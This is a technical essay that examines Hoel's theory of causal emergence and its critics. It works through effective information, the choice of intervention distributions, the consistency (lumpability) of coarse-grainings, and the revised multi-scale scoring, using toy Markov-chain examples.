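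His argument about powers is less decisive than it looks. The two experiments contain the same kinds of physical events, but EI measures how the effects of an intervention differ from those of its alternatives, and the alternatives can change while each event stays the same. Hoel could say that causal power is comparative in this way, but he would then have to explain why a particular set of alternatives is right for each scale, which is what Aaronson asked him to do.

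### A separate trial for each scale

Hoel replies that each causal model should have its own fair test, in which the analyst sets each of the model's states equally often. He compares this to a randomised trial. He says that how often people use a light switch makes no difference to its causal connection with the bulb, and should not affect a measure of that connection.

Hoel argued in the comments on Aaronson's post that, if Aaronson were right, nobody could measure the connection between a switch and a bulb without first counting the microscopic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". The curve h(p) lends this reply some support. If "up" had 99 times as many microscopic arrangements as "down", setting all the arrangements equally often would put the switch down in one trial in a hundred. A perfectly reliable switch would then score 0.08 bits, which would be useless to an electrician.

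In April 2021 Hoel added another argument in *a primer on causal emergence*. Some macroscales leave out part of a system. Using the macroscale's distribution at the microscale would mean leaving out the same part there, so the microscale would no longer be the most detailed description. He concludes that forcing one distribution on both scales turns one of them into a copy of the other.

These replies justify testing a switch with equal proportions, but not subtracting the result of one test from that of another. The comparison with randomised trials is also weaker than it seems. Randomisation removes confounding whatever the proportions are, so a trial that gives a drug to one patient in eight is as valid as one that gives it to half. Both estimate the same difference in recovery rates, though the unequal trial needs more patients to be equally precise. But the mutual information between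 treatment and recovery would usually differ between the two trials, because it depends on the design of the trial as well as on the drug.

Yuan and colleagues defend equal proportions in another way. If the analyst sets the states equally often, the result depends only on the transition matrix, not on which states the system visits, so it describes the mechanism alone. They add that equal probabilities are the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information about the input. Researchers still define the measure this way. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), which separates the effects of single variables from those that several have jointly, also sets the states equally often.

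But other quantities, such as Shannon's channel capacity, also depend only on the transition matrix. For the eight-state chain, capacity is the top of the curve, 1 bit, at both scales. Judging each scale by its capacity would test each one under suitable conditions, as Hoel wants, but the macroscale would never score higher than the microscale. Capacity also stays at 1 bit however many reason codes the log contains.

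Hoel gave his best-known response to the data processing inequality when commenters on the blog raised it. He answered that the theorem conflicts with causal emergence no more than with Shannon's proof that good codes make noisy channels reliable. The theorem is about processing a message that has already arrived, whereas a code changes what the sender puts in. This is correct, and it explains how the score can rise. But a code doesn't increase the capacity of the channel it uses. By the same reasoning, a good macroscale helps an analyst use the causal capacity that the microscale already has.

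Hoel also suggested in 2017 that the experimenter may not be needed, because "nature itself may intervene upon a system" with regular frequencies. If those frequencies happened to set some macroscale's states equally often, the system would in a sense operate at that scale. Aaronson answered that unknown influences could produce many other distributions. Another problem is that both scales would have to share the one distribution that occurs in nature. If something outside the eight-state chain paused it half the time, both scales would have 1 bit.

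### Interventions that an agent can make

If neither equal proportions nor natural frequencies settle how to choose the interventions, one option is to start from what somebody can actually do to the system. *Causal Geometry* (Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) takes this approach for continuous systems. Such systems need something like it because "equally often" has no fixed meaning for a continuous quantity. For example, if you choose a dimmer's angle uniformly at random, the brightness will be uniformly distributed only if it increases linearly with the angle.

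Their main illustration is a dimmer that runs from 0 to 1 and controls a bulb whose brightness also runs from 0 to 1. With perfect precision, it would carry an infinite amount of information. Real users make errors, however. Let δ be the typical error in setting the dial, ε the typical error in the resulting or perceived brightness, and f′(θ) the rate at which brightness changes at the dial setting θ. When the errors are small, Chvykov and Hoel's approximation for effective information comes to:

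EI ≈ log₂ [1 / (δ√(2πe))] − ½ ∫ log₂ [1 + ε² / (δ² f′(θ)²)] dθ

The first term depends on how many settings the user can reliably choose between. The integral over the whole dial is the loss from settings whose effects are hard to tell apart. The loss is large wherever turning the dial a long way barely changes the brightness. If both errors are 0.03 and brightness rises in a straight line, the first term is about 3 bits and the loss is half a bit. The dimmer's EI is then 2.5 bits, equivalent to between five and six perfectly distinguishable settings. Chvykov and Hoel compared dimmers with that amount of error, and the straight-line one had the highest EI.

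They then compare a continuous dimmer with one that the user only ever turns fully up or fully down, which makes it a switch with 1 bit of EI. When errors are small, the continuous dimmer has more EI. As errors grow, its EI falls below that of the switch, because EI is an average over all the settings and the middle ones become almost useless. Someone with shaky hands or poor eyesight therefore gets more information per intervention by treating the same dimmer as a switch.

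In a second example, an experimenter treats two species of bacteria with two antibiotics. The experimenter can measure only the total population, and wants to know whether to model one species or two. When each antibiotic acts mainly on its own species, the answer depends on the time of measurement. Soon after treatment, a one-species model has the highest EI. Somewhat later, the two-species model does. Once most of the bacteria are dead, the best model has one parameter, which describes how much the two death rates differ. When each antibiotic strongly affects both species, the full two-species model is never the best, so the choice of model depends on the available antibiotics as well as on the bacteria.

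Chvykov and Hoel accept this conclusion. They say that solid objects are good units for us because we handle them with forces weaker than those that hold their atoms together, and that a creature using much greater forces would need a different model. They still spread the interventions evenly, but over the range that an agent can carry out, so what counts as "evenly" depends on how that agent is described.

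This is the most defensible version of the first theory's method, because the distribution of interventions now has a basis in fact. The data processing inequality still applies, however. A person with an ordinary dimmer who uses only its two ends gets the same information as someone with a switch. The inequality is no objection to using causal geometry to identify which interventions are worth making. But causal geometry cannot show that the scale with the highest EI is the scale at which the system's causes operate, since two agents with different tools may find different scales for the same system.

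### Do other measures depend on the distribution?

*Consilience in Causation* found causal emergence with many measures besides EI. Most of the measures compare the probability of an effect after a given cause with its probability otherwise, so applying them requires a distribution over the alternatives. The study also varied this distribution. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) reported an earlier version of the study in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*.

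Comolatti and Hoel consider three distributions. They reject the observed distribution, which a system settles into when left to run, as a basis for causal claims, because under it a system that always settles into one state would have no causes. Neither would a ring of gates that copy one another perfectly but happen to be in the same state. In the eight-state chain, the observed distribution also isn't unique. Every value of p persists from step to step, so the answer depends on how the team started.

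The equal distribution avoids these difficulties but can include absurd alternatives. Suppose you ask a friend to water your plant while you are away, the friend forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if either your friend or the Queen of England had watered it, so an analyst who gives every alternative equal weight must blame them both equally. Comolatti and Hoel think the equal distribution works well when the model is already limited to sensible possibilities, such as the states of a set of connected logic gates.

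Comolatti and Hoel prefer a local distribution, which covers only the alternatives close to what actually happened. For example, if three on-off elements are in state 001, the analyst might consider that state and the three states that differ from it in one element, each with probability 1/4. A local distribution leaves out the Queen, though they admit that it doesn't specify how close an alternative must be to be included.

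Their main test system has sixteen states in two groups of eight. Every state leads to some state in the other group, so the macroscale always alternates between two states. They then varied how random the microscale transitions were and how often those transitions converged on the same states. The measures showed cases of causal emergence under all three distributions, mostly where the microscale was noisy or its transitions converged. Groups of unequal size and networks of unreliable logic gates gave similar results.

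The one exception was EI with the observed distribution, which showed no causal emergence when they averaged it over the whole system, though it did for some individual transitions. They explain that EI then becomes ordinary mutual information, which cannot be higher at a macroscale, and reply that mutual information isn't generally regarded as a measure of causation. That is a good reason to distrust the observed distribution, but it doesn't answer Aaronson, who never asked for it. He asked that both scales share a distribution, and he was content for the analyst to set the microscale states equally often. In the version with two groups of eight, doing so also sets the groups equally often, so the average EI can't rise there either.

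The results for the other measures are harder for a critic to dismiss. One comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who measured a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect:

strength = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | any other state)

The table applies this to the eight-state chain, again with the pause set with probability p:

| p | One agent works → a particular agent works next | One agent works → the team is working next | The team is working → the team is working next |
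|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1 |

The macroscale cause in the last column has the maximum strength at every value of p, and both microscale causes are weaker. Part of the difference is trivial, because "a particular agent works next" is a much narrower event than "the team is working next" and so is harder to bring about. But the cause in the middle column is still weaker than the one in the last column, even though they have the same broad effect. If the first agent hadn't had the turn, another might well have had it, and the team would have been working anyway.

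In this sense, it seems perverse to credit the first agent with keeping the team running. The data processing inequality doesn't bear on this, because it limits the total information that a full description of the present gives about the future, while Eells's measure concerns how much one particular cause matters to one particular effect. A detailed cause can matter less because it includes details that the effect doesn't need. The distribution doesn't affect which cause is stronger here, but it does affect the size of the difference, which shrinks from 0.99 to less than 0.01 as pauses become more common. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) concedes that the first theory needed equal proportions to detect emergence, and claims that the revised theory does not.

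Comolatti and Hoel's study has its own limits. They assume that the analyst knows the complete transition matrix, and they test a grouping chosen in advance instead of searching for the best one. Two of the measures gave odd results. One, which counts how much changes when a single element flips, showed causal emergence under every condition they examined, and the other, based on the work of David Lewis, averaged out to zero. Comolatti and Hoel suggest that neither may be a suitable measure of causation.

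### Choosing a distribution for a purpose

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) offers a simple rule for choosing interventions when the purpose is to measure control. It defines the causal entropy of an outcome as the average uncertainty that remains after someone intervenes on a possible cause. To calculate this average, the analyst must supply an "intervention protocol", which gives the probabilities of the interventions that somebody intends to perform. A supervisor who can only pause or restart the team has two interventions, so the two-state description is natural. An engineer who can also choose which agent takes a turn has more interventions and needs the microscale to represent them. If the supervisor expects to pause the team at one step in a hundred, the relevant figure is 0.08 bits per step, even though the pause always works.

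Someone who only wants to predict what an undisturbed system will do should use the observed distribution. The macroscale can't improve the prediction, but it may take far less measurement and computation.

Channel capacity is safer than EI for describing a mechanism without reference to any user, because it doesn't change when somebody adds irrelevant detail to the list of states. Setting each state equally often, as EI does, is reasonable for comparing systems with the same list of states, such as two versions of a circuit with the same gates.

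Questions about blame are usually about one event and need a small set of realistic alternatives. If a team of agents has done some damage, it helps to ask what would have happened with another agent in the same role, or with the same agents arranged differently. Giving every conceivable team equal weight would bring back the Queen of England problem, because far-fetched alternatives would count as much as realistic ones.

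A comparison between scales needs either the same distribution for both or a measure that gives the same result under every plausible distribution. In the eight-state chain, EI's result depends on which plausible distribution is used, but Eells's measure gives the same result under all of them, at least for the question of what keeps the team working.

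## Whether one can intervene on a group of states

After deciding how often to set each group of states, an analyst must still choose which states within that group to set. The choice matters for many groups, but it didn't in the small team, because the job kept running whichever agent had the turn.

### A job in two stages

Suppose a team does a job in two stages. In state a the first agent prepares the work, in state b the second agent finishes it, and in state c the job is over. Each stage takes one step, so a leads to b, b leads to c, and c repeats. An analyst might naturally merge a and b into one state, A, meaning "in progress". The effect of setting A then depends on how the analyst sets it, because one step later the job is still in progress if the analyst used a but over if the analyst used b.

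Under Hoel's averaging rule, the analyst uses a in half the trials and b in the other half. The macroscale matrix then gives A an even chance of leading to A or to c. Here is the probability that the job is still in progress:

| Steps after setting A | Set by way of a | Set by way of b | Average of the two | Macroscale matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
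| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

After one step, the macroscale prediction is correct on average but wrong for each of the two ways of setting A. After two steps, it is wrong even on average, because it gives a 1/4 chance that the job is unfinished when every job is over by then.

### Eberhardt and Lee's critique

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) found both of these faults in Hoel's theory. The fault in the first row is ambiguity, since one macroscale intervention covers several microscale interventions with different effects. The fault in the second row is that marginalisation (leaving out some moments, such as every second step) and abstraction (merging states) do not commute. In the two-stage job, A never leads to A if you skip every second step and then merge, but it does so a quarter of the time if you merge first. Eberhardt and Lee blame both faults on Hoel's averaging and on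 the equal distribution over interventions, which they regard as foreign to the system.

Total cholesterol is an old example of an ambiguous variable in the literature on causation. It includes HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. The LessWrong post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* imagines someone reading studies that used diet to change people's cholesterol. The studies disagree about whether high cholesterol causes heart disease, but the disagreement disappears once the reader treats HDL and LDL as separate variables. As *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out, the ambiguity would remain even in experiments without confounding or random error.

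One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's draft noted, in comments the journal published, that a causal model can average over patients who respond differently to the same treatment. Mixing different versions of the treatment does cause trouble, because causal modeling relies on the assumption that a cause has the same influence however someone brings it about.

Another reviewer was less convinced by the cholesterol example and argued that if HDL and LDL work against each other, lumping them together should lower the measured causal power, so Hoel's method would not choose that grouping. The two-stage job supports this argument, since merging a and b lowers EI from 0.92 to 0.31 bits. A search for the highest EI would therefore keep them separate.

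The search isn't always so lucky, though. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reproduces a three-state chain that earlier critics had used to expose a weakness in Hoel's theory:

| Now | Next: state 1 | Next: state 2 | Next: state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The microscale has 0.66 bits of EI. Merging states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.68, while either of the other two pairings lowers it to 0.01 or less, so the first theory selects the merger of states 1 and 2. But the system is twice as likely to leave the group from state 2 as from state 1, and the macroscale replaces both probabilities with 0.15.

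The other fault is small in this chain. If the analyst sets the two states equally often, the true chance of still being in the group after two steps is 0.725, and the macroscale predicts 0.7225. The case against the first theory here therefore rests on ambiguity and on a gain in EI of less than 0.02 bits. The example proves that maximising EI does not guarantee a sound grouping, but not that the typical result is badly wrong.

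### What makes a grouping consistent

A coarse-graining is consistent if every state in a group has the same total probability of leading to each group. For any two states i and i′ in the same group, and for every group G:

Σ p(j|i) = Σ p(j|i′), with both sums taken over the states j in G

Mathematicians call a Markov chain lumpable when it meets this condition. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* states the condition as a requirement that running the microscale and then merging states gives the same result as merging states and then running the macroscale.

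In a consistent grouping, Hoel's averaging is harmless because each member of a group gives the same row. The analyst can divide the trials among the members in any proportions and get the same macroscale matrix. That removes the ambiguity about which group comes next. It also removes the error over several steps, since the macroscale has the right probabilities for the next move wherever the system is within its group.

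The first theory's main examples pass this test because, in both versions of the eight-state chain and in the ring of AND gates, the present macroscale state alone determines the next one. The critique therefore does not invalidate those calculations, but it does apply to the theory's general rule for choosing a scale.

Ambiguity is the more basic of the two faults, because it can occur without the other. Suppose that one of two agents never pauses the job and the other pauses it a fifth of the time, and that they draw lots for the next turn whenever the job isn't paused. If an analyst gives each agent the first turn equally often, the team is still working after one step with probability 0.9, and after two steps with probability 0.81. The macroscale predicts exactly these figures, but a supervisor can't use it to predict what will happen after handing the job to a particular agent.

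For groupings that fail, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* defines a closure defect, which is the largest distance between the results of the two routes over the relevant starting states. Measured as the gap in probability after one step, the defect is 0 for the eight-state chain, 0.05 for the three-state chain above and 1/2 for the two-stage job. Changing the weights for a and b cannot bring the two-stage job's defect below 1/2. If the macroscale assigns probability r to staying in A, it is off by 1 − r when the team starts in a and by r when it starts in b, and one of these errors is always at least 1/2.

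### The same requirement for causal models in general

Researchers who study causal abstraction ask when a simple, high-level causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Their models can be any set of variables linked by cause and effect, including Markov chains. A map translates each detailed state into a high-level state. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) lists commutativity with interventions among the key properties such a map needs. This means that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model.

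Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define a series of increasingly strict versions. The first is "exact transformation", which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017 for models with probabilities. Under this definition, a convenient choice of distribution can hide differences between detailed states. Similarly, in the first row of the table for the two-stage job, the even split makes the macroscale look correct. Beckers and Halpern's "uniform transformation", for deterministic models, prevents the choice of distribution from hiding such differences. In "abstraction", the map between the levels also determines which interventions count, and "strong abstraction" includes all the potential interventions in a model, not only those on a permitted list.

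The two-stage job fails because "set the team to A" corresponds to two detailed interventions with opposite results. It is normal, though, for several detailed interventions to correspond to one high-level intervention. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) assumes that they can, and uses the consistency requirement to derive a measure of how far a high-level model falls short.

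Requiring exact agreement may also be too strict. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. In one of its examples, a weather model, many detailed wind maps would realise the same high-level intervention. The modeller assigns each map a probability and accepts the high-level model if its expected results are within a chosen distance of the detailed model's.

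That approach would allow an even split between a and b, but only as a claim about how people actually intervene. If supervisors always start a job at the first stage, setting A means setting a, and the job will certainly be in progress a step later. This removes the ambiguity, but the macroscale still fails at the second step, because a matrix in which A always leads to A implies that the job will never end.

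*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* keeps the even split within each group, but also lets an analyst merge only the states being set and leave the next state in full detail. In the two-stage job, this has the reverse effect. Setting A leads to b or c with equal probability, and the detailed description then correctly puts every job in state c after two steps. It is still ambiguous what setting A means.

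### Tests for consistency

Hoel and his collaborators had begun to check their macroscales before Eberhardt and Lee published. In *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*, Klein and Hoel (2019) compared walkers moving at random along the links of a network with walkers on its coarse version. Both sets of walkers had the same starting distribution, and Klein and Hoel added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the walkers' expected positions over time. A coarse version was accurate if the walkers behaved identically on both networks.

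They also built more elaborate groups that pass this test more often. Some weight each member by how often walkers visit it in the long run, or by how much traffic it receives from a particular neighbour. Others have an entrance and an exit, separated by a one-step delay. The last kind would describe the two-stage job correctly, but only because the entrance is a and the exit is b, so nothing has been merged. In a larger group, an entrance and an exit might still replace dozens of nodes.

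Klein and Hoel tested the version with long-run weights on 1,000 simulated networks of 25 to 35 nodes, and only four still showed any divergence after 1,000 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they started the walkers only on nodes outside the groups and compared positions only on those nodes. They said this would reflect the whole network except in unusual circumstances, but the two-stage job is one such case. Its only ungrouped state is c, and a walker that starts in c stays there on either description, so merging a and b would pass the test. Checking late also favours the macroscale, because by step 500 the job is over on both descriptions.

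In his 2026 paper, Hoel discards every inconsistent macroscale. The preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes a stricter test in which he starts a walker on every possible state and sums the divergence between the microscale and macroscale descriptions over the next five steps. Any sum above zero disqualifies the macroscale. If the two descriptions agree on the first step from every state, the macroscale is consistent by definition and will stay accurate at every later step, so checking the other four steps is only a precaution.

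This answers both of Eberhardt and Lee's complaints about the groupings that pass, but not their complaint about the choice of distribution. However, very few groupings of real systems would pass. If one agent pauses the job on 10% of its turns and another on 10.1%, an exact test puts them in separate groups. Anyone working with measured probabilities would need to set a tolerance for how large a closure defect they will accept.

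*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) considers every way of grouping a system's states, including the inconsistent groupings. A system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. The paper reports that checking for consistency did not significantly change the results, but it does not show the data.

The critics' three-state chain shows why those data would be useful. Jansma and Hoel score each scale by its effectiveness, without multiplying by the logarithm of the number of states. Merging states 1 and 2 raises that score from 0.42 to 0.68. But this grouping is inconsistent, and so are the other two pairings. Under the rule in Hoel's 2026 paper, the only merger left is of all three states into one, and the gain disappears. The check may well make little difference to the broad patterns that Jansma and Hoel describe across many systems, but it can determine whether a particular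 system has any causal emergence at all.

### Consistent descriptions that add nothing

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* distinguishes two kinds of error in a grouping. The first, the closure defect, measures whether the macroscale can reproduce the merged behaviour of the microscale. The second concerns whether a macroscale state can stand in for the detailed states it replaces. The paper notes that the original search for the highest EI ignored the closure defect, and that later researchers added a requirement that macroscale states predict microscale states to a given accuracy. It holds that both errors must be small for a coarse-graining to be usable.

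One error can occur without the other. Suppose that seven agents take turns in a fixed order, and that a paused team stays paused. Merging the seven turns into one state, "working", is perfectly consistent, since a working team keeps working whoever's turn it is. But someone who knows only that the team is working has a one in seven chance of naming the agent who goes next, while someone who knows whose turn it is now can name the next agent with certainty. If the agents instead draw lots for each turn, the chance is one in seven even for someone who knows whose turn it is now.

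The fixed order also shows why consistency is not evidence of causal strength. Each of the eight microscale states leads to a different next state, so effectiveness is already 1. Merging states keeps effectiveness at 1 but cuts EI from 3 bits to 1. The macroscale description of the team is accurate, but it improves neither measure.

Some consistent groupings destroy all the causal information. In the two-stage job, merging b and c instead of a and b passes every test, because b and c both lead to c. The macroscale then has two states, "preparing" and "past preparation", and both lead to "past preparation" with certainty. Its predictions are perfect, but they are the same whichever state the analyst sets, so EI falls from 0.92 bits to 0. In the extreme case, merging all of a system's states into one makes the prediction always correct, because there is only one state to predict.

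Hoel criticises theories that look only for macroscales whose behaviour can be described independently of the details. He argues that consistency identifies valid compressions, but that a separate measure of causation is needed to tell whether a valid compression contributes anything. In his 2026 paper, he therefore discards the inconsistent macroscales before comparing the causal strength of the rest.

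## The view that causal power is spread over many scales

After discarding the inconsistent macroscales, an analyst still has to decide what the remaining scales contribute. Under the first theory, the analyst would keep only the scale with the highest EI, even if that meant dropping the microscale. Hoel now regards this as a mistake, because many systems seem to work at several scales at once. A computer, for example, has circuits, machine code and an operating system, and nobody has to choose one of these as the real computer. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, a post in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel attributes the mistake to habit. He, Albantakis and Tononi had been developing integrated information theory, which requires one dominant scale, and they carried that requirement over to a theory that didn't need it.

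The revised theory gives each scale a score from 0 to 1 and credits a macroscale only with what it gains over finer scales.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The score combines two quantities that, according to *Consilience in Causation*, underlie most measures of causation. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability that e follows when the analyst sets c. Its necessity is high if e rarely follows when the analyst sets something else:

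sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | any other state)

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives Eells's measure. To score a whole scale, the analyst averages over all transitions, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

In the small team of two agents and a pause, setting the first agent makes each agent equally likely to work next, so each of these transitions has a sufficiency of 1/2. If the analyst instead sets one of the other two states at random, the probability that a given agent works next is 1/4, because the second agent leads to that agent half the time and the pause never does. The necessity of each transition is therefore 3/4. The pause scores 1 on both measures. The weighted averages are 2/3 for sufficiency and 5/6 for necessity, which gives a combined score of 1/2. Merging the two working states raises the combined score to 1.

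Hoel mostly uses the information-theoretic counterparts of these quantities, determinism and specificity, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy:

score = determinism + specificity − 1 = determinism − degeneracy

The revised theory uses EI divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. This is the same quantity as effectiveness in the first theory, and for the small team it rises from 0.58 to 1. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, Hoel added noise and shared effects to an eight-state system in small steps, and the two versions of the score fell in much the same way. The revised theory therefore needs no new measurement, but the analyst uses the result differently.

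### A path from the microscale upwards

A path is a series of coarse-grainings, each of which merges states of the one before. The gain at each step is the new score minus the previous one, and the total gain along the path is the system's causal emergence.

Hoel demonstrates this on an eight-state chain in which four of the states have identical transition probabilities. The microscale scores 0.66, and merging those four states raises the score to 1. These figures fit a team of four agents who draw lots for every turn, with a supervisor who has four different kinds of pause, each of which lasts until the supervisor ends it. The steps are then easy to calculate:

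| Scale | States | EI in bits | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscale | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | |
| Two agents merged | 7 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Three agents merged | 6 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| All four agents merged | 5 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.13 |
| All four agents and one kind of pause merged | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second row has seven states, so the analyst sets each in a seventh of the trials. Four are pauses and three are working states with the same effects. From the state the analyst set, you can therefore predict only which pause comes next or that the team will be working. This information amounts to (4/7) log₂ 7 + (3/7) log₂ (7/3) = 2.13 bits. Dividing by log₂ 7, or 2.81, gives 0.76.

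Once all four agents are in one group, every state leads with certainty to a different state, so the score can't rise any further. Hoel continues his path until only two states are left. These last scales are perfectly consistent with the microscale, but they get no credit because they don't raise the score.

To choose a path, Hoel first finds the consistent macroscale with the highest score. If several tie, he takes the one with the most states, here the one with five. He then follows the longest series of consistent scales from the microscale to that macroscale. For a large system, he suggests merging states until the gains become negligible, although an analyst who stops too early may miss a larger gain at a coarser scale.

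No scale can score more than 1, so the microscale's score limits the total gain. Hoel thinks every large system with enough structure may have some macroscale that scores close to 1, at least if the analyst allows other kinds of macroscale or relaxes the consistency rule. If he is right, the amount of causal emergence in a large system will mostly reflect how noisy or degenerate its microscale is, and the distribution of the gains would be more informative than their total.

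### How evenly the gains are spread

Hoel calls a system top-heavy if most of the gain comes near the end of the path, and bottom-heavy if most of it comes near the start. He measures the spread with a quantity called emergent complexity. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then:

emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is the entropy of the shares. It is zero if one step provides the whole gain, and log₂ L if L steps provide equal shares. It does not depend on the microscale's own score.

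Hoel compares two eight-state systems whose paths both end in two groups of four. In the first system, the members of each group are interchangeable. The score rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and the last merger adds 0.18, so the system is top-heavy. Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second system, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three. The total gain is only 0.13, but the largest single gain comes earlier on the path, and the emergent complexity is 2.56 bits (2.07 in the preprint). The maximum for six mergers is 2.58 bits, so the gains are almost even.

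Hoel concludes that the second system has causal structure at intermediate scales. He may be right, but the measure can also be high when there is no such structure. The agents in the team with four kinds of pause are interchangeable, so no two of them form a distinct unit. Yet the path merges them one at a time, and each partial merger is assigned a gain. The three gains have an emergent complexity of 1.57 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. Hoel suggests dividing by the maximum to compare paths of different lengths, which gives this team a score of 0.99, the same as his second system.

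The order of the mergers can matter too. Suppose two teams of four agents compete for a job. Whichever team has the job keeps it, and its members draw lots for every turn. The system has two blocks of four states, and each state leads with equal probability to any state in its own block. Merging agents from the two teams alternately gives an emergent complexity of 1.73 bits. Making two mergers in one team before starting on the other gives 1.66 bits. Merging the whole of one team first makes the score fall at the third step, from 0.36 to 0.31, and the formula doesn't allow negative shares. These paths are equally long and their scales are all consistent, so Hoel's rule doesn't choose between them.

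### Every coarse-graining at once

Jansma and Hoel remove the need to choose a path. They score every possible coarse-graining and compare each one with all the finer scales that lead to it:

gain = score of this scale − highest score of any finer scale below it

The scales with a positive gain are called the system's emergent hierarchy. The number of scales to check rises quickly, from 15 for a system with four states to 52 for five and 4,140 for eight.

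Their five-state example has one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 scales contribute, counting the microscale. The largest gain comes from the scale that groups the states into source, cycle and sink, which is how most people would describe the system.

The method is less selective for the two competing teams. The obvious macroscale, which records only which team has the job, scores 1, compared with 0.58 for the best scale below it. But at least 209 other macroscales, all partial mergers of interchangeable agents, also have positive gains. For example, there are 49 ways to divide both teams into two groups each, and all of them have a gain of 0.08.

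The gains of these 210 macroscales add up to about 9.7, although no scale can score more than 1. In a newsletter post, Hoel compares the method to cutting up a pie fairly, which doesn't fit this case. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the gains don't generally add up to 1, but say that in practice their sum reflects the total possible score. They mostly plot the average gain among scales with the same number of states, so these plots don't depend on the sum. They also mention that Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, might provide a division that preserves the total. Until someone works that out, a scale's "contribution" is how much more it scores than finer scales, not its share of a total.

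Jansma and Hoel next tried networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as an equally likely transition. Forty states have more than 10³⁵ coarse-grainings, too many to check, so they used a search that repeatedly merges the pair that gives the best score, following several branches. They grew the networks one node at a time and varied how strongly new nodes preferred to attach to well-connected ones. The gains clustered near the microscale when this preference was weak, but the systems became top-heavy when it was strong and most nodes attached to a few hubs. The change came at or slightly above the strength that produces a scale-free network, which has a few highly connected nodes and many sparsely connected ones.

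Complexity also peaked around that point. Here Jansma and Hoel measured it as the product of two factors. The first, as before, is the evenness of the gains along paths. The second is how much the gains differ among scales with the same number of states. The second factor partly corrects the fault in the earlier measure, because partial mergers of interchangeable agents all have the same gain and so add little to the measure. The evidence is still thin because each setting had five simulated networks, the search may have missed important scales, and the analysis still included the inconsistent macroscales.

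They can also build a system in which only one macroscale contributes. Their method uses cycles in which each state repeats with probability 0.2 and passes to the next with probability 0.8. Suppose six agents in a ring pass a turn around in this way, and a seventh state, in which the team is paused, always repeats. The microscale scores 0.78. Merging neighbours in pairs lowers the score to 0.64, because the merged state doesn't show whether the turn is about to leave the pair. Merging all six agents' states raises it to 1. The seven states can be coarse-grained in 877 ways, and every other macroscale scores lower than the microscale.

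### Whether the interventions still matter

Hoel still recommends setting the states of each scale equally often, but he no longer treats this as necessary for detecting causal emergence. In his newsletter post, he describes the old dispute over this practice as "side-stepped".

In the example of the two competing teams, setting all eight agents equally often also gives each team the job in half the trials, so both scales have the same distribution. EI is 1 bit at both scales, because from the starting state you can learn only which team will have the job next. But the score is 1/3 at the microscale (1 bit divided by log₂ 8) and 1 at the macroscale (1 bit divided by log₂ 2).

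Hoel's demonstration begins with two blocks of this kind. At both scales he uses the distribution the system settles into when left to run, so the macroscale's distribution is the merged version of the microscale's. He then makes each state more and more likely to repeat. The gain in the score shrinks steadily and disappears when every state repeats with certainty and the microscale is perfect. Under the first theory, there is no gain at any stage.

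So the score can rise when both scales share a distribution, without violating the data processing inequality. For any distribution, the score is the mutual information between the state the analyst sets and the next state, divided by log₂ n. Merging can't increase the mutual information, but it always reduces log₂ n. The score therefore rises whenever merging reduces the mutual information by a smaller proportion than it reduces log₂ n.

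That doesn't always happen. The next table compares three systems. For the middle column of scores, the analyst sets all the microscale states equally often and then merges them. For the last column, the analyst sets the two macroscale states equally often.

| System | Microscale | Macroscale, same distribution | Macroscale, its own equal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing teams of four | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
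| Seven agents who draw lots, and a pause | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Six agents in a ring, and a pause | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1 |

When the scales share a distribution, the gain stays the same for the competing teams but falls by more than half for the seven agents who draw lots. For the ring, the gain becomes a loss, so the only macroscale that contributed no longer does. Each system would also keep to the shared distribution if nobody intervened, so this is the same kind of test as Hoel's.

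Jansma and Hoel say that the existence of emergence in the revised theory doesn't depend on any particular distribution. Hoel's demonstration supports the weaker claim that some systems show emergence without a separate equal distribution at each scale. Whether a given macroscale contributes can still depend on the choice of distribution. Jansma and Hoel defend using an equal distribution at each scale with the light switch argument that Hoel used against Aaronson. They also argue that a merged microscale distribution would be only observational at the macroscale. But if the analyst set the microscale states deliberately, the merged distribution also describes interventions, because setting any agent in a team gives that team the job.

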